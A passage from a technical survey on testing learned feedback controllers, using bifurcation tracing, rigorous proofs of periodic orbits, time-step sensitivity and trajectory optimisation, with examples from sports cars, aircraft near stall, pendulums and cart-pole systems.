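The first $n$ columns of $J$ form the closed-loop matrix $A$ from the standard stability test, so the tester gets the eigenvalues at each point with almost no extra work. In the example, the single eigenvalue is $3 - 3x^2$, which equals −1.32 at the starting point, −0.04 just before the fold and +0.92 just after. The equilibria beyond the fold are unstable, so a simulation would never have settled on them.

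A real eigenvalue passing through zero usually marks a fold. In a symmetric system it can also mark a pitchfork, where two mirror-image equilibria branch off from the symmetric one. If a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses from negative to positive real part, the equilibrium continues to exist but an oscillation begins, with an initial frequency given by the imaginary part. This is called a Hopf bifurcation. *Bifurcation theory applied to aircraft motions* finds a Hopf bifurcation at the angle of attack where aerodynamic damping vanishes, and derives a criterion for whether the resulting oscillation is stable. If it is, the aircraft starts to rock gently, but an unstable oscillation gives no such warning because nearby motions grow away from it.

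A fold can also make the state depend on the parameter's history, which is called hysteresis. In the example, the state drops from 1 to −2 when $c$ rises slowly past 2, then stays on the lower branch until $c$ falls to −2. Mehra and colleagues warn that after such a jump in an aircraft, recovery controls that work in normal flight may do nothing or make the motion worse. A test that only sweeps a parameter upwards will show where control is lost, but not how far the pilot has to lower the parameter to regain it.

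### Steady cornering in a sports car

Rucco and colleagues apply the algorithm to a rear-wheel-drive sports car. Their model has one front and one rear tyre, realistic tyre curves, and load transfer, the shift of weight between front and rear as the car accelerates, brakes or turns. In a steady turn, the speed, sideslip angle and rotation rate stay constant, which gives three equations. The five unknowns are the speed, the cornering acceleration, the sideslip angle, the steering angle and the slip of the driven rear wheel.

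The equations leave two unknowns free, so the steady turns form a surface. Fixing the speed reduces this surface to a curve, which the algorithm can follow from straight driving, where everything except the speed is zero. The published curves are for speeds of 20, 30 and 40 metres per second. When the tyres' slip angles are below about 5 degrees, these curves lie close to those for an idealised tyre whose force grows in proportion to its slip. At larger angles, only the idealised tyre's force keeps growing.

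The cornering acceleration then reaches a maximum at a smooth fold. For every value below the maximum there are two steady turns, with nearly the same sideslip angle but different steering angles and amounts of drive. One uses modest steering, while the other has the front tyre turned well past its peak. The branch of this second turn continues until the steering reaches 90 degrees, where the front tyre only pushes against the car and provides no cornering force.

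An acceleration-limit diagram leaves out some steady slides, including the turns with the front tyre past its peak. If a learned controller drives the car into one of these turns, the car still holds the bend at the intended speed, so a log of speed and path looks normal, but more steering now produces less cornering. A tester should therefore also record the steering angle and compare it with both solutions. Near the maximum the two solutions are close together, and a small steering error is enough to cross between them. As before, the eigenvalues with the controller included determine whether the car will stay in a steady turn.

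Leaving load transfer out of the model changes the shape of the surface. In the full model, the front tyre reaches large slip angles while the rear stays within a few degrees of its direction of travel. Without load transfer, the reverse is true. Load transfer has this effect because the car points slightly into the bend in a fast turn, so part of its cornering acceleration acts along its length and shifts load from the front tyre to the rear, as speeding up would. This gives the rear more grip and the front less. A controller trained in the simpler simulator would therefore be trained at the limit on a car whose rear slides, although this car's actual problem is that its front runs wide.

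With the wheelbase fixed at 2.45 metres, moving the centre of mass far enough forward produced steady turns in which the driver steers away from the bend, as in rally counter-steering. A controller trained with one weight distribution could therefore steer in the wrong direction at the limit with another.

### Aircraft near the stall and beyond

Aircraft engineers have used these methods since the 1970s, because flight at high angles of attack produces sudden jumps that linear analysis cannot explain. Mehra and colleagues studied three jets with five motion variables and three control surfaces. In one of them, with ailerons and rudder centred, moving the elevator past 9.3 degrees sent the aircraft into autorotation, a continuous roll without aileron input. They also claimed the first demonstration of Hopf bifurcations in aircraft dynamics. *Bifurcation and Limit Cycle Analysis of Nonlinear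 Systems* (Carroll and Mehra, 1982) extended the work to departure, spin entry and wing rock, a sustained rolling from side to side. Later work covered other aircraft, including the F-14 in *Application of Dynamical Systems Theory to Nonlinear Aircraft Dynamics* (Jahnke, 1990). *Numerical continuation and bifurcation analysis in aircraft design* (Sharma, Coetzee and colleagues, 2014) is an industrial account of the subject, co-written by engineers at Airbus.

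*A nonlinear stability analysis of aircraft controller characteristics* (Gill, Lowenberg and colleagues, 2014) is the closest precedent for testing a learned controller, because it keeps the flight controller in the loop. The plant is NASA's Generic Transport Model, a scaled-down airliner with aerodynamic data that extend well past the stall. Engineers had tuned the first controller at a single flight condition, with an angle of attack of 4.28 degrees, and it followed commands well near that condition. The continuation parameter was the pilot's commanded angle of attack.

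Along the trace, Hopf bifurcations occur at 12 and 12.7 degrees, with a small pitching oscillation between them in the stall region. A third occurs near 21 degrees, in the sideways motion. On nearby branches of steady descending turns, the corresponding oscillations grow until the elevator and ailerons hit their stops, and the aircraft rolls violently. A second controller, which blends three designs for 4.28, 13 and 22 degrees, removed all of these oscillations.

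Two findings by Gill and colleagues show why such a diagram needs careful reading. Straight flight under the first controller was unstable even at low angles of attack, because of a slow spiralling tendency that a pilot can easily correct. They judged this instability by how long a deviation takes to double. If they had used only the sign of the eigenvalue, they would have rejected an acceptable controller. The uncontrolled aircraft also has a stable steady spin that simulations could reach only if they started exactly on it. Continuation finds such states easily, but other tests are needed to show whether a real disturbance would lead to them.

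Gill and colleagues also multiply the controller's gains by a common factor and use that factor as the continuation parameter. At zero the aircraft flies without the controller, and at one it has the controller as designed. They report earlier work in which this method revealed an isolated branch of unwanted steady states. The branch disappeared only when the factor exceeded one, so it was present with the controller as designed, even though that controller had met its handling requirements.

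### Putting a neural network in the loop

The algorithm needs little change to handle a neural controller. The corrections need the derivatives of $f(x,\pi(x),\lambda)$, which automatic differentiation supplies by applying the chain rule to each operation in the program. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) trains controllers by differentiating through a plant model and a network connected in a loop, so the necessary code already exists for a controller trained this way. If the network has memory, its internal state becomes another unknown. If the controller acts at discrete steps, the equation becomes $f(x,\pi(x),\lambda) - x = 0$.

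When engineers have data from the plant but no equations, they can train a second network to model the plant. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) fits a network to a system with tipping points at parameter values of about 6.45 and 9.93, then draws the bifurcation diagram by finding the roots of the trained network. The diagram depends on the data near the tipping points, where measurements tend to be scarce.

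The starting point needs more care than usual. An engineer who derives a control law normally makes sure that it commands exactly the right action at the target. A trained network commands approximately the right action, and the closed loop then settles somewhere else. If the network's command at the target $x^{\ast}$ is wrong by a small amount $e$, the actual equilibrium $\bar x$ is at

$$\bar x - x^{\ast} \approx -A^{-1}B\,e ,$$

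where $B = \partial f/\partial u$. The displacement is small when $A$ is far from singular and grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero. A resting position that drifts away from the target as conditions get harder is therefore an early sign of a fold.

In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) measured what this does in practice. Their plant is a version of Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, with 64 state variables and two controls. They trained networks to imitate an optimal controller using between 8 and 128 recorded trajectories, with ten networks for each number of trajectories. For each network, they solved for the actual equilibrium, computed the eigenvalues there, and ran 100 simulations from the edge of the training region.

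Ordinary networks had to reach high accuracy before the equilibrium was even locally stable. Some very accurate ones still failed in simulation, including one that followed the optimal path closely for about 15 time units and then diverged. Accuracy on held-out data predicted stability poorly because it measures errors in individual commands, not their effect on the closed loop.

Their remedy is to build the target into the network's structure:

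$$u = \sigma\big(u^{\ast} - K(x - x^{\ast}) + N(x) - N(x^{\ast})\big).$$

Here $u^{\ast}$ is the correct command at the target, $K$ the gain of a standard linear controller, $N$ the trained network and $\sigma$ a smooth limit on the command. At $x = x^{\ast}$ the two network terms cancel, so the target is an equilibrium whatever the weights. All the controllers with this structure passed the simulations, even the inaccurate ones. A follow-up, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022), also cancels the network's slope at the target, which guarantees local stability. The tester then learns very little from tests near the target, because even a badly trained controller passes them. The guarantee does not cover the size of the region of attraction.

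### A one-neuron controller on the pendulum

The pendulum with the weak motor is small enough to do the whole exercise by hand. Take a controller with a single neuron,

$$u = -2\tanh\!\left(\frac{k\theta + d\omega}{2}\right), \qquad d > 0,$$

where $\omega = \dot\theta$. The factor of 2 keeps the torque within the motor's limit, and near upright the law reduces to $u = -k\theta - d\omega$. The rod is in equilibrium if $\omega = 0$ and

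$$15\sin\theta = 6\tanh(k\theta/2).$$

Upright is an equilibrium for every $k$. Its eigenvalues are the roots of $s^2 + 3ds + 3(k-5) = 0$, so it is stable exactly when $k > 5$. For these values of $k$ there are two more equilibria, one on each side, where the motor balances gravity but cannot correct a further tilt. Their eigenvalues are real with opposite signs, so they are unstable. They are tilted about 0.395 radians from upright for $k = 10$ and 0.27 for $k = 6$. As $k$ falls they move closer to upright, and at $k = 5$ they merge with it and it loses its stability. This is a subcritical pitchfork bifurcation, which is dangerous because it leaves no stable equilibrium near upright where the rod could settle.

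(A similar mechanism appears in *From Vision to Decision* (2026), where the slope of a tanh function fixes the point at which a navigation controller's compromise between two equal inputs becomes unstable. There the loss of stability serves a purpose, as it makes the controller choose.)

For a rod released from rest, the unstable equilibria are the edge of the region of attraction. With $k = 10$, a rod released at 0.39 radians comes back and one released at 0.40 falls. To find the edge for a moving rod, start next to an unstable equilibrium, in the direction that belongs to its negative eigenvalue, and run the simulation backwards in time. The path traces the boundary between recovery and failure. With $d = 2$ it gives these limits:

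| $k$ | Largest tilt that recovers from rest (rad) | Largest push that recovers from upright (rad/s) | Time constant of small deviations (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.395 | 1.46 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 1.17 | 1.8 |
| 5.1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 20 |
| Best possible controller | 0.41 | 1.56 | |

All three controllers pass the eigenvalue test. A tester who only nudged the rod would see it return quickly under the first controller and very slowly under the third. The slow return is useful evidence because it means an eigenvalue is near zero, but it hardly affects a score averaged over small disturbances.

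A test that ends too soon is especially misleading near the limit. With $k = 6$ and $d = 2$, a rod released 0.001 radians beyond the unstable equilibrium takes about four seconds to move another 0.1 radians.

A trained network would not be perfectly symmetric, so suppose the neuron has a small bias and responds to $k\theta + d\omega + 0.02$. It then applies about one per cent of the available torque when the rod is upright and needs none. With $k = 10$ the rod rests 0.004 radians off vertical, too little to notice, and with $k = 6$ it rests 0.02 radians off. As $k$ falls further, the resting position drifts towards the unstable equilibrium on the same side, and the two meet at a fold at $k \approx 5.30$, with the rod leaning by about 0.10 radians. The bias has replaced the pitchfork with a fold, and control is lost at a higher $k$ than in the symmetric case. The bias also makes the tracing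 easier, because the algorithm can now follow a single curve from the resting position round the fold to one of the two edges. The other edge needs a separate start.

Another equilibrium lies at about 2.73 radians, near the bottom, where the motor can also hold the rod. Its branch does not meet the upright branch for any positive $k$, so continuation from upright will not find it. With a little friction in the pivot, a dropped rod can come to rest there.

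A large network has no single $k$ to vary, but the tester can scale the network's torque instead, much as Gill and colleagues scale their gains. For the neuron with $k = 10$, the unstable equilibria reach upright when the motor delivers half its commanded torque. That fraction is a stability margin with a direct physical meaning, because a motor can deliver less torque as it ages or its battery runs low.

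### Networks with kinks

The continuation algorithm assumes that $F$ is smooth. The tanh neuron satisfies this, but many controllers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions and is affine in each. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) shows that in the region containing the target, the network acts as linear feedback plus a constant, which must be zero for the target to be the equilibrium. Training does not generally make it zero. Training works well despite the kinks at region boundaries because it needs derivatives only at almost every point, but a branch of equilibria is continuous and usually has to cross these boundaries, where $F$ is not smooth.

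Two ReLUs and a constant can exactly reproduce a law that applies $u = -(k\theta + d\omega)$ and clips it at ±2. This clipped law has the same slope at upright and the same torque limit as the tanh neuron, so the eigenvalues at upright are identical and tests near upright could not distinguish them. Yet with $k = 6$, the clipped law recovers the rod from any resting tilt up to 0.41 radians, compared with 0.27 for the tanh law, because it keeps its full slope until the motor saturates. The tanh law weakens well before that.

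Control also fails differently. As $k$ falls below 5, the upright position becomes unstable, but the rod doesn't fall. It settles at a slight lean, which increases from zero to 0.41 radians as $k$ drops to 4.86. At that point the leaning equilibrium reaches the corner of the control law, meets the unstable equilibrium and disappears. With $d = 2$, its largest eigenvalue is −0.14 just before the corner and +3.7 on the other side. The eigenvalue never passes through zero, so a program that checks for a zero crossing can miss the fold or misplace it.

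Newton's method can also go wrong at a corner by jumping back and forth between the rules on either side, and halving the step does not always stop this. One solution is to follow the branch to the boundary of its region, locate the crossing exactly and restart with the rule on the other side. Another is to round off the corners, as Gill and colleagues do for the limits of their control surfaces. The tester should then repeat the trace with sharper and sharper corners until the equilibria stop moving, because the comparison above shows how far rounding alone can shift the edge.

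## Unwanted oscillations in learned controllers and how to prove they exist

A closed loop that fails to reach its intended equilibrium may never come to rest. It can repeat the same sequence of states forever, a motion called a periodic orbit, or a limit cycle if nearby motions converge to it. Some periodic orbits are intended. For example, Da and Grizzle (2017), in *Combining Trajectory Optimization, Supervised Machine Learning, and Model Structure*, build a learned controller for a two-legged robot around an attracting periodic orbit, its walking gait. Others are unwanted, such as the spinning of a pendulum that should balance. Tracing equilibria does not reveal periodic orbits, except where a Hopf bifurcation hints at one.

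Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for unwanted orbits in two standard training tasks, the pendulum with the weak motor and a cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. For each task they trained a deep network with TD3, an actor-critic method, and then fitted simpler controllers to states recorded during training. The simpler controllers were a network with one layer of 10 neurons (25 for the cart) and short algebraic formulas, which engineers often prefer because they can read them. The formulas did badly until the researchers tuned their coefficients to raise the average score.

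### A formula that keeps the pendulum spinning

They also tested a pendulum formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published in 2021:

$$u = -7.08\sin\theta - \frac{13.39\sin\theta + 3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta} + 0.27 ,$$

with the torque clipped at ±2. In the training simulator it averages −150 points per episode, almost the same as the deep network's −149, and all of 100 simulated rods released from rest settled upright. When Cyranka and colleagues halved the simulator's time step, or changed the rule by which it advances the state, some of the rods went round and round instead. Every step on the orbits they proved costs at least 0.198 points, so the score falls without limit.

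The sign of $\cos\theta$ explains most of this. In the lower half of the circle, the formula's torque pushes a spinning rod onwards, which is also how it swings a hanging rod up. In the upper half, the torque mostly brakes the rod. On the orbit, the rod gains as much energy as it loses over a full turn. From the published starting states, with a time step of 0.001 seconds, the rod passes upright at about 1.8 radians per second. This is too fast for the weak motor, which can catch it only below about 1.56 radians per second.

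The orbit does not seem to be an artefact of the simulator. Cyranka and colleagues used two integration schemes, the rules that turn an equation of motion into time steps. With step $h$, explicit Euler computes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + h\,\omega_k, \qquad \omega_{k+1} = \omega_k + h\,(15\sin\theta_k + 3u_k),$$

while semi-implicit Euler uses the new speed $\omega_{k+1}$ in the angle's update. At a step of 0.01 seconds, one turn takes 1.66 seconds in the explicit scheme and 2.02 in the semi-implicit one. At 0.001 seconds the figures are 1.84 and 1.87. Since the two schemes approach a common value as the step shrinks, the orbit very probably exists in continuous time too. The coarse step used in training had hidden it.

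### Average scores under two integration schemes

Explicit Euler adds energy to the simulated pendulum, whereas the semi-implicit scheme keeps the energy within a narrow band. For small swings about the bottom with the motor off, each explicit step multiplies the energy by $1 + 15h^2$. At $h = 0.05$ the energy doubles roughly every second, although the real pendulum would gain none. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists the same kind of error among the causes of the gap between simulated and real walking robots.

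Scores at different time steps need to be corrected before they are compared. Halving the step doubles the number of rewards collected over the same motion, so a controller that behaves identically gets twice the total. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes this effect by multiplying each reward by the time elapsed during that step. The table applies an equivalent correction to the pendulum results of Cyranka and colleagues by halving the averages at 0.025 seconds.

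| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (training) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s, halved | Explicit, 0.025 s, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −149 | −139 |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −156 | −145 |
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 | −159 | −497 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | −166 | −510 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −216 | −455 |

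The deep network's average hardly changes between schemes, while the formulas' averages fall sharply. Cyranka and colleagues also describe the formulas' averages as falling when only the step is halved, but most of that drop disappears after the correction. The Landajuela formula's average falls by only 9 points in the semi-implicit scheme with a step of 0.025 seconds, even though some simulated rods already spin there, so the average barely reflects the fault.

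Training on the cart used the explicit scheme, and higher scores are better. Switching to the semi-implicit scheme lowers the formula's average score from 334 to 220 and the 25-neuron network's from 333 to 273, while the deep network's falls only from 383 to 381.

Cyranka and colleagues conjecture that robustness increases with the number of parameters. The comparison can't establish this, because the simpler controllers differ from the deep network in more than size. They are copies of it, and the formulas were then tuned for a high average in a single simulator.

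### Searching for the worst run

Random test episodes rarely start in the few states from which the controller behaves badly. Cyranka and colleagues search for the starting state with the largest accumulated penalty, using the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES. The algorithm draws a batch of starting states from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates each one, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the states with the largest penalties. It needs no derivatives, which helps when a small change in the starting state can completely alter the outcome.

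For the pendulum, the penalty is simply the negative reward. The cart needs a different one, because its reward, $\cos\theta$, depends only on the pole. A cart that races away with its pole upright scores well until it leaves the track and the episode ends. Cyranka and colleagues let the episode continue and use

$$p = -\cos\theta + \tfrac12\dot\theta^2 + \tfrac12\dot x^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the cart's position. With this penalty the search found a formula that holds the pole within about 0.01 radians of upright while the cart goes faster and faster.

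Over 1,000 steps of the pendulum, the worst run found for the Landajuela formula scored −5,391 in the explicit scheme at 0.05 seconds. The deep network's worst run scored −401 in the same scheme and −426 in the training simulator. One of the other formulas reached −9,869.6 in the training simulator. This equals $-1000\pi^2$, the score of a rod that hangs motionless for the whole run with the motor off. The formulas of that length command no torque at exactly that state, but any small push would start the rod swinging, so the failure is less alarming than its score makes it look. A tester who ranks failures by penalty alone would rank it above a spin that attracts rods from many starting states.

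The deep network's results on the cart are more worrying. With the 0.01-second time step used in training, even its worst runs over 2,000 steps scored well in both schemes. With a 0.005-second step in the semi-implicit scheme, the search found a run that scored −396,075. The average score was 761, or 380 after correcting for the step size, so the average did not reveal the failure.

### Writing an orbit as a system of equations

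A long simulated spin doesn't prove that the motion repeats for ever, since it could be drifting very slowly, or rounding errors could be sustaining it. To look for an exact repeat, let $g(h,x)$ be the state one time step after $x$, with the controller included. An orbit of $m$ steps consists of states $x_0, \dots, x_{m-1}$ that satisfy

$$G(x_0,\dots,x_{m-1}) = \begin{pmatrix} x_0 - g(h,x_{m-1}) + (2\pi j,\,0) \\ x_1 - g(h,x_0) \\ \vdots \\ x_{m-1} - g(h,x_{m-2}) \end{pmatrix} = 0 .$$

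The integer $j$ counts full turns, because a rod returns to the same position after one full turn but its angle has increased by $2\pi$. With $p$ state variables, there are $pm$ equations in $pm$ unknowns. Cyranka and colleagues take a stretch of a bad run that ends close to the state where it began and correct it with Newton's method, as in continuation. This gives a candidate orbit $\bar x$ at which $G$ is almost zero.

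The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to the candidate. Choose a radius $r_*$, and let $A$ be a numerical approximation to the inverse of $DG(\bar x)$, the matrix of derivatives of $G$. The theorem asks for three bounds:

$$\|A\,G(\bar x)\| \le Y, \qquad \|I - A\,DG(\bar x)\| \le Z_0, \qquad \sup_{\|\delta\|\le r_*}\|A\,(DG(\bar x+\delta) - DG(\bar x))\| \le Z_2 .$$

$Y$ bounds the next Newton step, which is small if the candidate is good. $Z_0$ bounds the error in $A$ as an inverse, and $Z_2$ bounds how much the derivatives change within $r_*$ of the candidate. If

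$$Z_0 + Z_2 < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{Y}{1 - Z_0 - Z_2} \le r_* ,$$

then $G$ has exactly one zero within $r_*$ of $\bar x$. The reason is that the map $x \mapsto x - A\,G(x)$ sends this neighbourhood into itself and shrinks the distance between any two of its points by at least the factor $Z_0 + Z_2$. Such a map, called a contraction, has exactly one fixed point, and at that point $G = 0$.

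The computer evaluates the bounds in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, then rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up after each operation. The true value therefore lies between the limits despite rounding errors.

A map with one variable is small enough to check by hand. In *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics*, Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy (2025) use $x_{k+1} = 3.2\,x_k(1-x_k)$, which alternates between two values near 0.513 and 0.799. If we take these rounded values as the candidate and measure size by the largest component, $Y$ is about 0.00046 and $Z_0$ is zero apart from rounding. $Z_2$ is about $22.2\,r_*$, so choosing $r_* = 0.001$ gives 0.022. The quotient is then 0.00047, which is less than $r_*$, so the proof is complete. The two values are much further apart than the error bound,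 so the orbit has period two and is not an equilibrium counted twice.

The theorem does not determine whether an orbit is stable. The usual eigenvalue test for discrete steps does, when applied to the product of the derivative matrices around the orbit. In this example the product is 0.16, so the orbit is stable. Alonso Mozo and colleagues also used the same method to prove that thousands of unstable orbits exist. Cyranka and colleagues report finding only stable ones, because they look for candidates by running simulations forwards, and these move away from unstable orbits. An unstable orbit can still matter. In one of their runs, a formula stayed close to an unstable orbit for most of the 17.8 seconds it took to settle, which is longer than the 12.5-second episode.

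### The deep network's orbit and the limits of the proof

Cyranka and colleagues proved that periodic orbits exist for the deep network on the cart, which they believe was the first such proof for a deep controller. At a time step near the one used in training, the orbit lasts 74 steps in the explicit scheme and 69 in the semi-implicit one. The pole rocks by at most 3.5 and 3.0 degrees respectively, about once every 0.7 seconds. The mean penalty is about −0.9 in both cases, where −1 would be perfect balance. The network therefore never brings the pole to rest. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the requirement, since the rocking might wear out a gearbox but would pass most tests of balance.

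The proof applies to time steps of about 0.0098 seconds rather than exactly 0.01. An oscillation whose natural period isn't a whole number of steps may never return exactly to its starting state, even if it looks periodic in a plot. When the proof fails for this reason, Cyranka and colleagues treat the step size $h$ as an additional unknown and add one equation to fix the starting point on the orbit. This gives an exact orbit at a slightly different step size.

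Proofs about long runs that don't repeat are harder. The simulation has to run in interval arithmetic, and the intervals widen because each step starts from the previous step's widened interval. For one pendulum formula, 1,000 steps needed 163-bit numbers, about three times the precision of double-precision arithmetic. For the deep network, with layers of 400 and 300 neurons, the intervals became too wide to prove anything about the penalties of its worst runs, so the −396,075 is a simulation result without a proof. The orbit proof avoids most of this widening because each row of $G$ applies the simulator only once.

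The method also needs $G$ to be smooth near the candidate. The code stops with an error if an interval contains a kink, such as the point where the torque reaches its limit, so it cannot prove the existence of an orbit that passes through a kink. Both plants are small, with two and four state variables, and Cyranka and colleagues leave larger plants to future work.

### Treating the time step as a test variable

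A simulator can also create an orbit that the real plant doesn't have. In *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, Rychlik (2026) studies a two-variable system integrated by Heun's method, a more accurate relative of explicit Euler. He proves by computer that the simulation has a four-step cycle that attracts nearby trajectories and doesn't exist in the continuous system.

Testers should vary the time step and the integration scheme just as they vary wind or friction. It is most useful to repeat the worst runs already found, first with half the time step and then with another integration scheme. An orbit that keeps its shape and period as the step shrinks probably comes from the plant and controller. If the orbit vanishes, the coarse step created it. Testers should also repeat the search at the finer step, because the training step may have hidden other failures.

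In the experiments of Cyranka and colleagues, the controller issues a new command at every simulator step, so halving the step size made the simulated motion more accurate but also made the controller react twice as often.

With $k = 10$ and $d = 15$, the one-neuron pendulum controller from the previous section balances the rod in continuous time. If it updates only every 0.05 seconds, each correction to the rod's speed overshoots, and the upright position becomes unstable for any $d$ above about 13. The semi-implicit simulator then settles into a two-step orbit. The motor's torque alternates between about +1.1 and −1.1 newton-metres at every step, while the rod tilts by only 0.002 radians. This lowers the score by about 0.002 points per step, so the average score hardly changes. With updates every 0.025 seconds, the limit on $d$ rises to about 27 and the orbit disappears.

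Whether this orbit is a real fault depends on the hardware's update rate. A controller that updates 20 times a second would shake the motor in the same way, but one that updates 40 times a second would not. The simulator should therefore hold each command for the hardware's actual update interval and simulate the physics in smaller steps within that interval. The tester can then vary the update interval as a separate test.

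### Work since 2023

Research since 2023 has made the proof method easier to apply and produced other ways to find unwanted long-term behaviour. None of the later work described here proves that an orbit exists for a learned controller on a plant larger than the cart and pole.

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, start many simulations at random and count where they end. Their first score is the total height of the significant peaks outside the goal region divided by the height of the goal's peak, so a score near zero is good. A second score restarts the simulation from each unwanted peak and gives that peak less weight if some of the runs still reach the goal. Both scores are better at detecting states where the system gets stuck than at detecting oscillations, because the end states of oscillating runs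 are spread around a loop and may not form a peak high enough to count.

Another approach covers the whole state space instead of following chosen runs. *Morse Graphs* (2022) divides the space into cells and runs a short simulation from each to find which cells the system can move to next. Any equilibrium, periodic orbit or chaotic motion must lie in a group of cells that the system can keep revisiting. This method also finds unstable orbits, down to the size of a cell, but like other grid methods it suits only plants with few state variables. *MORALS* (2023) and *V-MORALS* (2026) need fewer cells because they divide a space with fewer variables, which a network learns from data. *V-MORALS* describes its result as a formal guarantee, but it computes the transitions with a trained model, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

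Some learned controllers never repeat the same motion exactly. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained controllers with three leading methods, including TD3, and found chaotic motion in simulated standing, walking and running tasks. When motion is chaotic, tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially, so two tests that start almost identically can soon diverge. A search for exact repeats could miss this behaviour.

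Controllers with memory can also oscillate internally. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found stable cycles in the combined state of network and environment in mazes and video games. They consider these cycles helpful because the system returns to them after a disturbance. They attribute the cycles partly to the tasks restarting regularly while the network keeps its memory, so the finding may not carry over to a machine that runs without restarts.

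Safety filters can introduce unwanted oscillations into a loop that didn't have them. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that the filtered loop can have unwanted equilibria and limit cycles, and gives an example in which a stable unwanted equilibrium exists for every stabilising linear controller. The filter keeps such a system safe but prevents it from reaching its target, so a test that counts only safety violations would pass it.

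## Driving a vehicle to its limit by trajectory optimisation

A car in a lane change or a chicane never settles into a steady turn, so traced equilibria and acceleration-limit diagrams are not enough to show how fast it can go. Vehicle researchers therefore compute the whole motion by trajectory optimisation. The optimiser chooses the steering, drive and braking directly, so the result describes the car's limit rather than a particular controller's. Testers can then give a learned controller a manoeuvre that the car can perform, at least in the model.

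### The least-squares problem

Rucco and colleagues, who traced the steady turns of a sports car, also used their model to compute fast manoeuvres. They write down a desired path and speed, which may be too ambitious, and look for the possible motion that comes closest:

$$\min_{x,u}\ \tfrac12\int_0^T \Big(\|x-x_d\|_Q^2+\|u-u_d\|_R^2\Big)\,dt+\tfrac12\|x(T)-x_d(T)\|_{P_1}^2$$

subject to $\dot x=f(x,u)$ and $x(0)=x_0$. Here $x_d$ and $u_d$ are the desired states and commands, and $\|z\|_W^2$ means $z^TWz$, so a larger entry in a weighting matrix makes that deviation more expensive.

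When the car cannot do what the tester asks, the weights determine how it falls short. Suppose the earlier 50-metre bend, with a friction coefficient of 0.9, turns through a right angle. The car's limit there is 21 metres per second, and the tester asks for 22. The car could either slow to 21 metres per second or stay at 22 on an arc of 55 metres radius, which passes about 2 metres inside the desired path at the middle of the bend. The problem does not include road edges, so the second solution may take the car off the road.

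Trajectory optimisation solvers start from a first guess, improve it in steps and stop when no small change helps. The result is a local minimum, which may be a poor guide to what the car can do. Suppose a bend needs 90 per cent of the front tyre's peak force, and the first guess has the tyre turned well past the angle of peak force, where it delivers only 80 per cent. Straightening the wheel slightly raises the force to 90 per cent, and the search stops there because straightening it further would give more force than the bend needs. In this solution the car follows the path with its front tyre sliding, although a much smaller steering angle would have given the same force.

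### A first guess from steady turns

A desired path and speed don't specify the vehicle's sideslip angle, rotation rate or steering. Rucco and colleagues calculate these by treating each instant as part of a steady turn and solving the steady-cornering equations with the speed and curvature at that instant. They join the solutions into a curve they call a quasi-static trajectory.

No car could follow this curve exactly, because the equations ignore the time a car takes to start or stop rotating, but the error is small in gentle driving. Rucco and colleagues also weight the path and speed much more heavily than the quantities they filled in, so the optimiser can easily depart from those quantities.

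If the bend is too tight for the speed, the steady-cornering equations have no solution. In their sports-car data, the tyres have a peak friction coefficient of 1.69, nearly twice the value in the example above, but at 30 metres per second the car still cannot hold a bend tighter than about 54 metres in radius. For such bends they construct the desired curve using idealised tyres whose force keeps growing with slip, while the car that has to follow the curve keeps its realistic tyres.

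### The projection operator

One way to search is to vary the commands, simulate the car with each version and keep the changes that lower the cost. This often fails on unstable plants because small changes in the commands can cause very large changes in the motion, as Hauser explains in his 2010 lecture slides, *Projection Operator Strategies in the Optimization of Trajectory Functionals*. The pendulum with the weak motor has this problem near upright. With the motor off, a tilt of a billionth of a radian grows to 0.13 radians in five seconds.

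The remedy, which Hauser (2002), in *A Projection Operator Approach to the Optimization of Trajectory Functionals*, introduced, is to put a feedback controller inside the calculation. Take any curve with states $\alpha(t)$ and commands $\mu(t)$, whether or not the plant can follow it, and simulate

$$\dot x=f(x,u),\qquad x(0)=x_0,\qquad u=\mu(t)+K(t)\big(\alpha(t)-x\big).$$

The projection operator $\mathcal P$ turns the curve $(\alpha,\mu)$ into the motion $(x,u)$ by simulating the equations of motion with feedback, so the result obeys those equations. If the curve is already a possible motion, the feedback makes no correction and $\mathcal P$ leaves the curve unchanged.

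The pendulum's rod cannot stay at a lean of 0.1 radians with the motor off, because gravity would tip it further. If a curve specifies this motion, projecting it with the earlier feedback gains of $k=10$ and $d=2$ gives a rod that starts at 0.1 radians and settles at about 0.20, where the feedback torque balances gravity. This motion is possible but not close to the original curve. The optimiser can get closer by changing the curve so that $\mu$ includes a steady torque of 0.5 newton-metres against the lean, which keeps the rod at 0.1 radians.

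The gain $K$ only keeps the calculation stable. *Minimum-time trajectory generation for quadrotors in constrained environments* (2017), which applies the method to drones, notes that $K$ is unrelated to the controller that flies the computed trajectory. $K$ also provides no evidence about a learned controller under test.

### Newton descent and morphing

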